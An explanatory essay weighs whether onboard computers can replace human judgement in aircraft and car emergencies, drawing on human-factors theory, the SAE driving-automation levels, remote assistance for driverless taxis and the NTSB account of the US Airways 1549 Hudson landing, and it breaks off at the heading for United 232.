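# Can onboard computers replace human judgement in aircraft and car emergencies?

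## What an emergency demands, and what onboard computers do today

Airliners and many cars carry computers that can steer, control speed and, in some designs, complete a whole trip without anyone touching the controls. Most of this work is routine. An emergency is a situation in which continuing as planned would probably cause serious harm and there is little time to act. The possibility of an emergency is the usual reason for keeping a trained person in charge. Engineers, regulators, pilots' unions and philosophers disagree about how strong that reason still is, for both aircraft and cars. A car can usually stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do, and this difference affects nearly every comparison between the two.

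### Five tasks

Handling an emergency means noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it, choosing a goal, pursuing it and telling others. Suppose the crew of an airliner smell smoke over the ocean. They have to work out whether it comes from a galley oven or from wiring behind a panel. Then they choose where to land, perhaps on the nearest runway or on a more distant one with better weather. They fly there while talking to air traffic control, the cabin crew and the passengers. A driver whose car starts pulling to one side on a motorway goes through the same tasks in less time.

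Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use similar divisions. *User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2022) cites a four-stage scheme from Parasuraman and colleagues: acquiring information, putting it together, selecting an action and executing it. The scheme doesn't include telling others, but the traditional list of a pilot's duties does. *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives those duties as flying, navigating and communicating, with managing onboard systems added later.

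In practice the tasks overlap, and a new fact can reopen a diagnosis that seemed finished. Choosing a goal is a different kind of task from the other four. Two pilots can agree on every fact about the smoke and still disagree on whether to land now on a short, wet runway or fly for another forty minutes with a possible fire. Settling that takes contextual judgement, which means deciding what matters in a particular situation, including facts that no designer of procedures or sensors took into account.

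### Skill, rules and knowledge

The usual vocabulary for the mental side of this work comes from *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, a 1983 paper by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs without conscious control, and the person usually cannot explain how they do it. Pilots use it to keep the wings level in gusts just above the runway, and drivers use it to catch a skid on ice. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, which may come from experience, a colleague or instructions like a cookbook recipe. A pilot follows a rule when answering an engine-fire warning with the engine-fire checklist, as does a driver who hears a siren and pulls over.

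People need knowledge-based behaviour when no rule they know fits the situation. They have to state the goal explicitly, think about how the system works, and test possible plans against the goal, either in practice or in their heads. The crew of Qantas flight 32 had to do this in 2010, after an engine of their Airbus A380 exploded and debris cut hundreds of cables. According to *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* in Communications of the ACM, the cockpit displays then gave nonsensical or dangerous advice, such as moving fuel from sound tanks into damaged ones. The crew ignored it and landed safely. Similarly, a driver who meets thick smoke and oncoming cars filling both lanes might conclude that the town ahead is evacuating from a wildfire, and turn round against the navigation system's advice.

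People do not reliably respond well to emergencies that no procedure covers. Rasmussen gives the example of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose operators later testified to the United States Congress. One said that the plant's instruments suited only the accidents its designers had anticipated. Another described the crew trying to decide which of several procedures applied, when nobody had written one for what was happening. Anyone who claims that humans supply the knowledge-based part of an emergency response has to explain why these trained operators, under stress, kept looking for a rule that did not exist.

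Automation has also changed the mix of these behaviours in a pilot's job. Xu writes that pilots in older cockpits worked mostly by skill, with some rule-following and a little reasoning from knowledge. In automated cockpits, they rely most on knowledge and least on skill, because they spend most of the flight supervising equipment. This change has reduced their physical workload but increased their mental workload.

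### What the computers do in an airliner

Passengers use the word "autopilot" for several systems that work together. A flight management computer holds the route, the autopilot itself moves the control surfaces, and an autothrottle sets engine power. Pilots choose among dozens of combinations, from fully manual to fully automatic. According to Xu, this equipment can do all the flying in normal flight except the take-off. Xu and colleagues say pilots fly manually for no more than ten minutes per flight on average.

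At an airport with the right equipment, the autopilot can also land the aircraft. It follows radio beams down to the runway, raises the nose just before touchdown and keeps the aircraft on the centreline. Airline crews use this mainly in fog. They pick the runway, set up the approach and stay ready to break it off. An emergency system such as Garmin Autoland, built for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, has to choose the airport as well as the runway.

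Flight envelope protection is flight-control software that blocks or softens pilot commands that would stall the aircraft (make the wings lose lift) or overstress it. Airbus favours hard protection, which, according to Xu, keeps the bank angle below 67 degrees and the pitch angle below 30 degrees whatever the pilot does with the stick. Boeing's soft protection lets the pilot exceed the limits in case escaping an emergency requires it, and the control column shakes as a stall approaches. Xu reports that the dispute over the two designs has gone on for years without being resolved. Both makers' aircraft crash so rarely that researchers lack the accident data to compare them properly.

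All of these systems run on fixed logic. They perform tasks that engineers defined in advance, and the pilots have to step in when a flight enters a situation the engineers didn't consider. For instance, an autopilot that loses trustworthy airspeed readings will typically disconnect and sound a warning. Passing control from computer to human, or back, during operation is called a handover. This design is reasonable with two trained pilots in their seats, but the crew may get the aircraft back just when the problem is hardest to diagnose.

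### What the computers do in a car

The most familiar emergency computer in a car is automatic emergency braking. Sensors measure the distance to an obstacle and how fast it is closing, and the software applies the brakes if the driver has not reacted in time. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard scheme among vehicle engineers, has six levels and covers only systems that drive for a sustained period. Automatic emergency braking falls outside those levels because it intervenes only for a moment while the driver keeps driving.

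| Level | Name | Who drives while the system is on | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human | The human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, with help in either steering or speed | The human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the human supervises | The human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, under set conditions | A human who must be ready to take over |
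| 4 | High driving automation | The system, under set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the important one for emergencies. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, iTeh Standards' international edition of the same text, gives examples of each level. When a Level 3 car loses a radar sensor, the system alerts the person in the driver's seat, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while that person takes over. When a Level 4 taxi has a serious fault, it turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The parked taxi is in a minimal risk condition, which is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated car is designed to reach when it cannot continue its trip. Passengers need not be able to drive, and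 designers may block them from taking over if doing so would make a crash more likely.

An airliner's designers can leave many failures to the crew, but a driverless taxi has no crew, so its designers must provide some response to every failure. This is feasible because the taxi can nearly always stop, and stopping is often tolerable. An airliner at cruising altitude has no equivalent option, since the nearest place to stop safely may be a runway an hour away.

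How acceptable a stop is depends on where it happens. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considers a car that stops in a live traffic lane. If the driveshaft has snapped in heavy traffic, nobody could have done better. If a collision with a deer has disabled the sensors, stopping there may be the best the damaged system can do, but a car with working sensors would have reached the shoulder. The post proposes counting the second case as a failure of the driving system, and judging such systems against what the vehicle and the road allowed. Otherwise, a car that merely stopped wherever it was would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would be meaningless. The argument is persuasive and applies to emergencies generally, because the most a computer can do depends on its own limits as much as on the situation.

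The levels are also easy to misread. They describe the roles the designers gave to the human and the machine, so a high level doesn't mean the machine performs its role well. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the scheme's terms and what car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers understand by them, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise.

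### The people behind a driverless car

Driverless taxis can receive remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation from a person elsewhere while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Waymo (2024), the American driverless-taxi company, describes it as an exchange of questions and answers. If road workers have set out cones in an odd pattern, for example, the car can send a question to an agent, who looks through its cameras, rewinds the footage if necessary and replies. The company says its software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The software can "use or reject" their advice, according to a company statement quoted by Futurism.

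Other firms set different limits on what remote staff can do. Aurora, which makes a driving system for trucks, told United States Senator Edward Markey that its specialists can only advise, never drive, and named an unusual road closure as a case that would benefit from human judgement (Senator Markey's office, *Company responses to RAO letter*). Tesla's staff can take control of the car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Senator Markey's office's *Remote assistance investigation report*. This is remote driving, so it is wrong to call it "assistance". The safety engineer Phil Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, goes further and argues that every driverless taxi in effect has remote drivers, so the safety of car and assistant should be judged together.

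Waymo's ratio of agents to cars suggests that software does most of the driving, but it does not show how often the cars get into situations their software cannot resolve. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a fleet's good behaviour in unusual situations is due to the computer rather than to remote agents.

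Remote help is also too slow when a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the car has only a second or two to react. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who needed to move a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting. He took about 30 seconds to get into it and nearly a minute, in contact with the company, to disengage the driving system and drive it into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode took under three minutes, which is enough time for a remote agent to sort out a blocked street.

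### Three questions, and three kinds of replacement

Whether a computer can match human judgement in an emergency involves three questions that may have different answers. The first is whether it can carry out the manoeuvre. This mostly depends on skill-based control, and engineers can test it by giving a human and a machine the same task and measuring the results.

People sometimes improvise in an emergency, reaching a safe outcome by a method that no procedure or training prescribed for that case. An airliner's fixed-logic systems are not built to do this. Xu suggests that software trained on the records of many experienced pilots might in theory cope with failures its designers never imagined, and driverless cars already rely heavily on software trained on examples. Experiments are needed to find out whether this kind of training produces anything like improvisation.

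An emergency may also demand a moral choice. The hardest case is a dilemma, in which every available action is likely to harm someone. Even a car that brakes and swerves better than any human needs some basis for choosing whom to swerve towards. Rasmussen's scheme gives little help here, because it describes a person who works out a goal in an unfamiliar situation partly from "overall aims" they already have. The moral question is what those aims should be for a machine and who should set them.

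The word "replace" also needs defining. Full replacement means that nobody on board can take over, as in a driverless taxi. Aviation's current proposals would replace one of two humans. In extended minimum-crew operation, one pilot would sit at the controls during cruise while the other rests; in single-pilot operation, only one pilot would be on board from take-off to landing. Pilots' unions oppose both, partly because a second pilot can notice a colleague's illness or mistake. Communications of the ACM reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has concluded that extended minimum-crew operation cannot yet be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Some designs move the second person to the ground. In one set of plans that Xu and colleagues review, a ground operator assists the lone pilot when something goes wrong and takes over the captain's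 duties if the pilot collapses.

A computer may also act only when the human cannot. Emergency braking steps in after the driver has failed to react, and a Level 3 car may stop in its lane when nobody answers its alert. For the single-pilot airliner, Xu proposes that if the pilot is incapacitated, the onboard system should find a suitable airport and land there while a ground operator watches and can take control. Such a system has a much lower standard to meet than a replacement for a healthy crew, because the alternative is an aircraft with nobody flying it.

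## Theoretical arguments for and against replacing human judgement

Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have argued for decades about whether a computer could replace a healthy crew or an attentive driver. Several of their arguments date from when engineers wrote every software rule by hand, so some premises need checking against newer systems.

### The foresight argument

The best-known argument for keeping a human in charge is that software can act only on situations its designers provided for, and designers cannot anticipate every situation. A trained person can sometimes cope with one that nobody anticipated. On this argument, a person will be able to handle some emergencies that the computer cannot, and removing the person will lead to deaths in those emergencies.

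The second premise is hard to deny. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the same point about written instructions for people. Operating procedures "cannot cover all the possibilities", so employers expect the operator to fill the gaps. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

The first premise is too strong. An autopilot can hold the wings level without identifying whether a gust, a fuel imbalance or a dented wing is causing the aircraft to roll. It measures the roll and corrects it, which can work even for causes the designer never considered. But the designer does have to foresee which quantities to measure, which controls will be available and what the goal is. A crew who smell smoke in a part of the cabin without a detector have information the computer lacks, however good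 its control logic. A more accurate premise would be that software acts only on the variables and goals its designers gave it. This version still supports the conclusion, but for fewer emergencies.

The third premise holds only some of the time. For example, the operators at Three Mile Island kept looking for a procedure that did not exist. According to Bainbridge, part of the reason is that trainers cannot simulate an unknown fault, and may not know how a system will behave in a fault they have predicted but never seen. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence".

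Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that keeping the human saves more lives overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that designers failed to foresee 500 out of 10,000 emergencies, and that a crew handles 95% of the foreseen emergencies and 60% of the others, while a computer handles 99% and 10%. The crew then saves 9,325 flights and the computer saves 9,455, even though the computer fails in 90% of the unforeseen cases. If 1,000 of the emergencies were unforeseen, the crew would save 9,150 flights and the computer 9,010. At these success rates, the crew saves more flights than the computer once unforeseen cases exceed about 7.4% of the total.

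Letting the computer handle foreseen emergencies and the crew handle the rest would give the best result, saving 9,705 flights in the first example. Airliner designers aim for something like this. But the crew would have to keep their 60% success rate after handing most of the flying to the computer, and Bainbridge's paper explains why they might not.

### Bainbridge's ironies, step by step

The argument begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, an arbitrary collection that usually includes the hardest ones. The operator must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

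Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. People mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved the output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, whereas beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. They will also find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

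Diagnostic skill also weakens without practice. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they learn to apply it by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. An airline pilot who flies manually for ten minutes per flight is in much the same position as those later generations.

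The operator also needs a current picture of what the system is doing, and this takes time to build. Operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over immediately must decide with very little information.

Watching the machine is no easier. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. A person also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because designers installed it to weigh more factors more quickly than a person can. The last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest spending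 on training.

These arguments count against making a person supervise a machine and take over at short notice. A designer could respond by giving the person more to do or by removing the person altogether. Bainbridge recommends different solutions for different processes. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically. A driverless taxi that parks itself after a fault fits this advice. Her example of a process that cannot simply shut down is an aircraft in flight. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the system.

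Some of the evidence she cites favours automation in an emergency. In a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers attributed this to the autopilot freeing the pilots from steering and giving them time to think. Automation can therefore help a crew in trouble despite the ironies, though a theory cannot predict how large each effect will be in a particular cockpit. The ironies have remained a concern. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited them in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields that depend on technology to look for places where they persisted.

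### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. He called this tacit knowledge, and a standard example is the ability to recognise a face. One argument against replacing human judgement in emergencies is that part of an expert's skill is tacit, and programmers can put into software only what somebody can state, so the software will lack that part of the skill.

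Stuart Dreyfus, an operations researcher, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, developed this argument for pilots with funding from the United States Air Force. *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979) compares two main accounts of how a pilot responds to trouble, with an intermediate one for pilots of limited experience. In the first account, the pilot notes separate facts such as altitude and runway length, sorts each into a category and looks up the response. A runway of less than 4,000 feet might count as "short", and the rule for an aircraft 200 feet above the start of a short runway might be to pull back on the controls, add power and go around for another attempt. The brothers accepted that a digital computer could do all of this.

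On the second account, an experienced pilot remembers many typical situations and sees the present one as similar to one of them, without having to say how. The pilot associates each remembered situation with a suitable action and with other situations it may turn into. For example, a pilot landing in a strong crosswind notices that the approach no longer looks like a normal landing and begins to see it as a go-around.

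In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) describe how a beginner moves from following rules to acting intuitively, through the stages of novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. A novice pilot applies rules to instrument readings. A competent pilot sees directly that the aircraft is too high on the approach, and a proficient one also sees which facts matter for the goal. An expert responds without working anything out, and a master is an expert who at times becomes completely absorbed in the task. Pilots reported that as experts they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying. They flew worse if they stopped to reflect on what they were doing.

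The evidence for the stages is rather thin, consisting of interviews with pilots, training manuals and published descriptions of how people learn chess and jazz piano. An expert who isn't aware of using rules might still be using them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede there is "no in-principle argument" against this, though they say no experiment supports it. They also cite a puzzle in which people had to choose which items to turn over to check a rule. With sealed letters and postage stamps, 22 of 24 people chose correctly, but only 7 did so with arbitrary symbols. This is good evidence that familiar settings help people think, but it doesn't rule out a machine making use of familiarity too.

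The theory has a bigger problem as a defence of human pilots. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, when no remembered situation fits, the pilot studies the instruments, uses principles learned in training to work out which part has failed, and recalls the prescribed action, such as ejecting. This is close to the explicit reasoning that the brothers thought a computer could carry out. Tacit skill is therefore most valuable in emergencies that resemble ones the pilot has met before, which are also the ones engineers have the best chance of automating.

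### When to trust an expert's intuition

Gary Klein, a psychologist who admires expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting its errors, tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, begins with Klein's research on the commanders of firefighting crews. The commanders usually came up with only one option, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two.

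Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. The commander recognises the type of fire, which brings a plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out in that building. If it would work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to modify it, and turns to the next most plausible action only if that fails. The method is fast because the commander takes the first acceptable option instead of comparing several. It depends on patterns that the commanders had learned over more than ten years.

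The two authors adopt a definition from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both psychology and artificial intelligence, who held that intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory. Expert intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who could tell that a newborn baby was developing an infection before the blood test was positive met both conditions, even though they could not at first say what they had noticed.

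Some rare emergencies meet these conditions better than others. Engine failures on take-off are rare, but their effects follow regular physical laws, and airline pilots rehearse them in simulators, where they see within seconds whether they responded correctly. A car skidding on ice behaves just as regularly, but most drivers never practise skids, so they have little reason to trust their instincts. An emergency like that of Qantas flight 32, in which so many things went wrong at once, doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody has had enough opportunity to learn how to handle it. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel structure has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding.

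Practice can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for a setting whose feedback teaches the wrong lesson. They cite the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, infecting them and so making his hunches come true. A flight simulator that models a rare type of stall inaccurately could mislead pilots in a similar but milder way, by teaching them cues that the real aircraft does not provide.

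A crew without a trustworthy intuition about the emergency as a whole may still have useful skills. Kahneman and Klein point out that most professionals are expert at some parts of their job and not at others. The Qantas crew had never met that combination of failures, but they had flown many approaches. Klein also counts noticing that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and this may lead a crew to ignore a display. However, people cannot tell from how a hunch feels whether it comes from skill, because a wrong one can feel just as certain.

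### Deciding what is relevant

Another objection to replacing human judgement comes from early research on artificial intelligence. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic and ran into what they called the frame problem. A program that works out the effects of moving a box also needs the information that the move doesn't change the colour of the walls or countless other facts. Listing everything an action does not affect would be impractical. Logicians have since found workable ways to handle this narrow version of the problem.

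Philosophers took up a broader version of this problem, asking how any thinker finds the few relevant facts without first examining all the irrelevant ones. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to save its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot works through the consequences of its plan one by one, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that the walls will stay the same colour. The argument against replacing human judgement is that an emergency can make almost any fact relevant, a machine cannot check every fact in the time available, and people have some way of going straight to what matters, so a person should make the decision.

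Onboard computers don't have to work out which facts are relevant, because their designers choose them beforehand. A program that ranks airports may use runway length, wind, distance and fuel. It won't process irrelevant details, but it also won't take into account that the nearest airport's fire crew is busy with another accident, unless it receives that information and is programmed to use it. Taking such facts into account is a large part of contextual judgement.

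The third premise is the weak one because, although people do jump to what seems relevant, under stress they may fix on one gauge and miss the others. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to have a computer track operators' eye movements to catch this tunnel vision. So the frame problem shows that deciding what matters is hard for any decision-maker, but not that people do it reliably in an emergency.

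### A stake in the outcome

Passengers often find it reassuring that the pilot faces the same dangers they do. The argument behind this feeling is that people try harder and take more care when their own lives are at risk, while a computer risks nothing, so having a person on board is safer.

Kahneman and Klein offer some support for the first premise. They note that the experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, and suggest that the personal danger of being wrong may be part of the reason. If so, much of the benefit of having a personal stake comes over the course of a career, as people prepare and learn the limits of their competence. During an emergency, the stake may do harm, since fear is a form of stress and high stress leads to errors. Many drivers also look at their phones while driving, even though they have as much at stake as anyone.

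A computer's lack of fear doesn't make it careless, because it applies the same procedure whether or not anything is at risk. Its makers can lose money, reputation or their licence to operate, which gives them a reason to test it well, although a weaker one than fear of death. The argument about personal danger does count against having an operator on the ground take over part of the crew's role, because the operator can panic or lose concentration like a pilot but doesn't share the pilot's danger.

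### Problem solving as search

The main theoretical argument for the computer also comes from Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell described solving a problem as a search through possible states. The solver begins in one state and looks for a sequence of moves, each changing one state into another, that leads to a goal. There are usually too many sequences to try them all, so the solver uses rules of thumb to pick promising ones. If emergencies are problems of this kind, and computers can search faster and more widely than people, computers should be able to find solutions that crews would miss.

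Gliding after an engine failure fits the description well. The state is the aircraft's position, height, speed and heading, the moves are turns and changes of speed, and the goal is a runway within reach. Emergency landing planners do this kind of calculation. A computer can compare thousands of glide paths in the time a pilot takes to consider one. Klein's commanders worked with one option at a time because people have to work that way.

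Smoke in an aircraft over the ocean is harder to treat as a search problem, because the crew don't know what state the aircraft is in and have to weigh one risk against another. A computer can search under uncertainty if someone supplies probabilities and specifies how bad each outcome would be. For an unprecedented fault, the probabilities are guesses. Deciding how bad each outcome would be is partly a moral judgement, and whether anyone can write such judgements down as rules is a separate question.

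Consistency is also a major advantage of computers. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human experts with statistical or mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 of the studies and the humans in 8, with no difference in the remaining 65. Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly beat people in two settings. In the first, cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently. In the second, everything is highly predictable and people fail only through occasional lapses of attention, as with the automatic trains at airports. Much of routine flying resembles the second setting, and so do the emergencies that engineers understand well.

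These results do not carry over to unprecedented emergencies. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for a good algorithm include confidence in the list of variables, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. An unprecedented failure has no body of similar cases. Statistical rules and human intuition both need past experience of the same type of problem. Without it, a human or a machine has to reason from general knowledge of how the aircraft works. Bainbridge judged that people do this impressively when they have time and less well when they don't.

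### Recombining known methods

Defenders of human pilots often reply that emergencies call for creativity. The philosopher Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds, which help test this claim. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in a new way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, as a chess player does with an unusual line of attack. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can think of things they previously could not.

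Much of what looks like improvisation in an emergency belongs to the first two kinds. Pilots know that uneven engine thrust turns an aircraft and that more thrust tends to raise the nose. A crew that loses its normal controls and steers with the engines is combining these facts for a new purpose. A computer with a model of the aircraft that includes the effects of thrust can search for the same combination. Kahneman and Klein similarly explain creative intuition as finding valid patterns in memory that few others would find. In their example, few people quickly think of "sky" as the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", though everyone accepts it once they hear it.

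The puzzle also exposes a weakness in the argument for the computer, because a solution that looks like a simple recombination afterwards may still be very hard to find. Whether an idea counts as transformational depends on the set of options the designer started with. A landing program limited to airports would need new rules to choose a river, whereas one that includes any long, flat surface among its options could evaluate the river under its existing rules. The result again depends on the designer's foresight, although the designer only has to think of surfaces in general and not of that particular river.

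### Systems that learn or plan

The argument from tacit knowledge is weakest against software that learns from examples. One of its premises is that programmers can put into software only what somebody can state, but nobody states the rules by which a trained neural network recognises a cyclist. The network learns from a very large number of examples and responds to new images according to their similarity to those, which is quite close to Dreyfus and Dreyfus's account of an expert. They had allowed for this in a footnote, where they say that recognising similarity is inexplicable if recognition means identifying separate features, but compatible with another type of physical processing system.

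The foresight argument also applies to learning systems, in a different form. Their designers have to collect or create training examples instead of listing situations. The pilots' records that Xu proposed as training material come overwhelmingly from normal flights. A simulator can generate millions of emergencies, including combinations of faults that no engineer imagined, but only if its model includes the parts that fail and reproduces their behaviour correctly. A learned system may also respond to an unfamiliar scene as if it were a familiar one, and its reported confidence may not reveal the mistake. Kahneman and Klein found that people can also make this mistake without realising it.

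A system that makes new plans during the flight relies less on examples. It uses a model of the aircraft to calculate what is still possible after a failure, so nobody has to foresee that exact failure. If damage has changed how the aircraft flies, the system must first estimate the change, and a wrong estimate may produce a plan the aircraft can't follow. The frame problem also looks like a less decisive objection than it did. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, so they can draw on facts that no aircraft designer would have listed, such as what traffic looks like when a town is evacuating. Tests are needed to find out whether they would pick out the right fact in time and never act on an irrelevant one.

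Learning does not remove Bainbridge's ironies and may make them worse. Xu reports that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley expects them to recur, because people pay less attention to a system as it becomes more capable and reliable. Xu adds that a system that keeps learning in service can change its behaviour, so pilots find its actions harder to predict than those of a conventional autopilot. Removing everyone from the controls eliminates the handover to a person on board, but a remote agent still joins each problem without having followed the events that led to it.

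### What theory leaves open

The invented comparison of crew and computer needed five numbers: the share of emergencies that designers had not foreseen, and the success rates of the crew and the computer in both foreseen and unforeseen emergencies. Theory gives reasons to expect the computer to do better in many foreseen emergencies and the crew to do better in some unforeseen ones, but it doesn't provide any of these numbers. The share of unforeseen emergencies also changes over time, because designers learn from every accident investigation about a failure they can provide for, while every new type of aircraft or car can fail in new ways.

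Theory also cannot establish how often crews succeed in emergencies that neither their training nor the designers anticipated; that requires records of what crews actually did. The arguments for human judgement depend heavily on this success rate, and critics can point out that such emergencies lack the conditions for reliable intuition.

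## Accident reports in which crews improvised

Defenders of human pilots often point to three flights: US Airways 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in New York in 2009; United Airlines 232, on which 112 people died in 1989 after the aircraft lost every normal flight control; and Qantas 32. Government investigators used flight recorders and crew interviews to report on all three, and their reports show what the pilots had practised, what written procedures covered and what the crews improvised. The US Airways and Qantas crews relied more on training and procedure than popular accounts suggest, while the United crew had to work out during the flight how to steer with the engines.

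### US Airways 1549

An Airbus A320 carrying 155 people took off from LaGuardia Airport on 15 January 2009. About two minutes later, at roughly 2,800 feet, it hit a flock of Canada geese and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The plane came down in the Hudson River three and a half minutes after the bird strike. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the cockpit recordings.

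According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the captain switched on the engine ignition about nine seconds after he saw the birds. He then started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity and compressed air, took over flying from the first officer, and asked him for the checklist for losing thrust in both engines. This took 18 seconds, and most of it was trained behaviour. Airlines teach crews to divide the work in an emergency, so that one pilot flies while the other runs the checklist. The first officer had recently finished his initial A320 course. According to *Airbus SAS A320-214, US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*, by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, he recognised at once that this failure was one of six for which he needed the paper handbook.

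The captain started the auxiliary power unit early because its compressed air might help to restart an engine and its electricity would keep other systems running. The checklist included this step, but the crew never got that far in it. Using his knowledge of the aircraft to reorder a known procedure was a modest form of improvisation.

The rest of the checklist was little help because its writers had in mind a failure at high altitude, where a crew has plenty of time. Part 1 covered restarting the engines and called for a speed of 300 knots, which a pilot would normally reach by diving. The first officer read this out and added, "we don't have that". The plane never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike. The crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in Part 1 and none of Part 2 or Part 3, which contained the instructions for landing on water.

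Their training had the same gap. The FAA notes that US Airways pilots practised double engine failures in the simulator only at high altitudes, such as 20,000 feet, and that the exercise typically ended when one engine restarted. They studied water landings in a classroom because the simulator could not reproduce them.

The crew therefore had to choose a landing place without a procedure or a rehearsal. Less than a minute after the bird strike, a controller offered a runway at LaGuardia. The captain replied that they could not use it and might end up in the Hudson. He turned down a second LaGuardia runway and doubted that he could reach a third, then asked about Teterboro, a New Jersey airport that had been about 9.5 miles away at the time of the bird strike. He agreed to try for it, but within about half a minute he had told the passengers to brace for impact. Ten seconds later the controller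 named a runway at Teterboro, and the captain answered, "we can't do it".

He chose the river because he did not think the aircraft had the height or speed to reach a runway safely. A glide that fell short of either airport would have ended among buildings, since by then the aircraft would have been too low to go back to the river. The river was long enough to allow for an error of a mile or more. He seems to have considered one option at a time, much as Klein's fire commanders did, while keeping the river as a fallback from the first minute. Investigators judged that the river gave the best chance of survival. They also used simulators to examine whether the aircraft could have returned to a runway.

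As the aircraft neared the water, the captain pulled back on his sidestick to raise the nose and slow the descent. By then the airspeed was falling towards 125 knots, and the flight envelope protection software raised the nose less than he commanded. According to the FAA, this protection "inhibited the flare". It also guarded against a stall just above the water, which could have been much worse than a hard landing. At that time Airbus did not train pilots in how the protection would change the aircraft's response.

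The crew and the flight-control computer achieved the landing together, but another piece of software made the captain's task harder. The A320 prioritized ground-proximity warnings over spoken low-speed warnings, so the crew heard repeated terrain alerts and none about their falling airspeed. The NTSB lists the captain's difficulty in holding his intended speed among the causes of the fuselage damage, and attributes that difficulty to overload.

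Less than half a minute before touchdown, the captain asked the first officer whether he had any ideas, and he replied, "Actually not." Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured. The NTSB credited the pilots' decisions, the cabin crew, the nearby rescuers and luck. The aircraft happened to carry slides that doubled as rafts, which were not required for that flight.

### United 232

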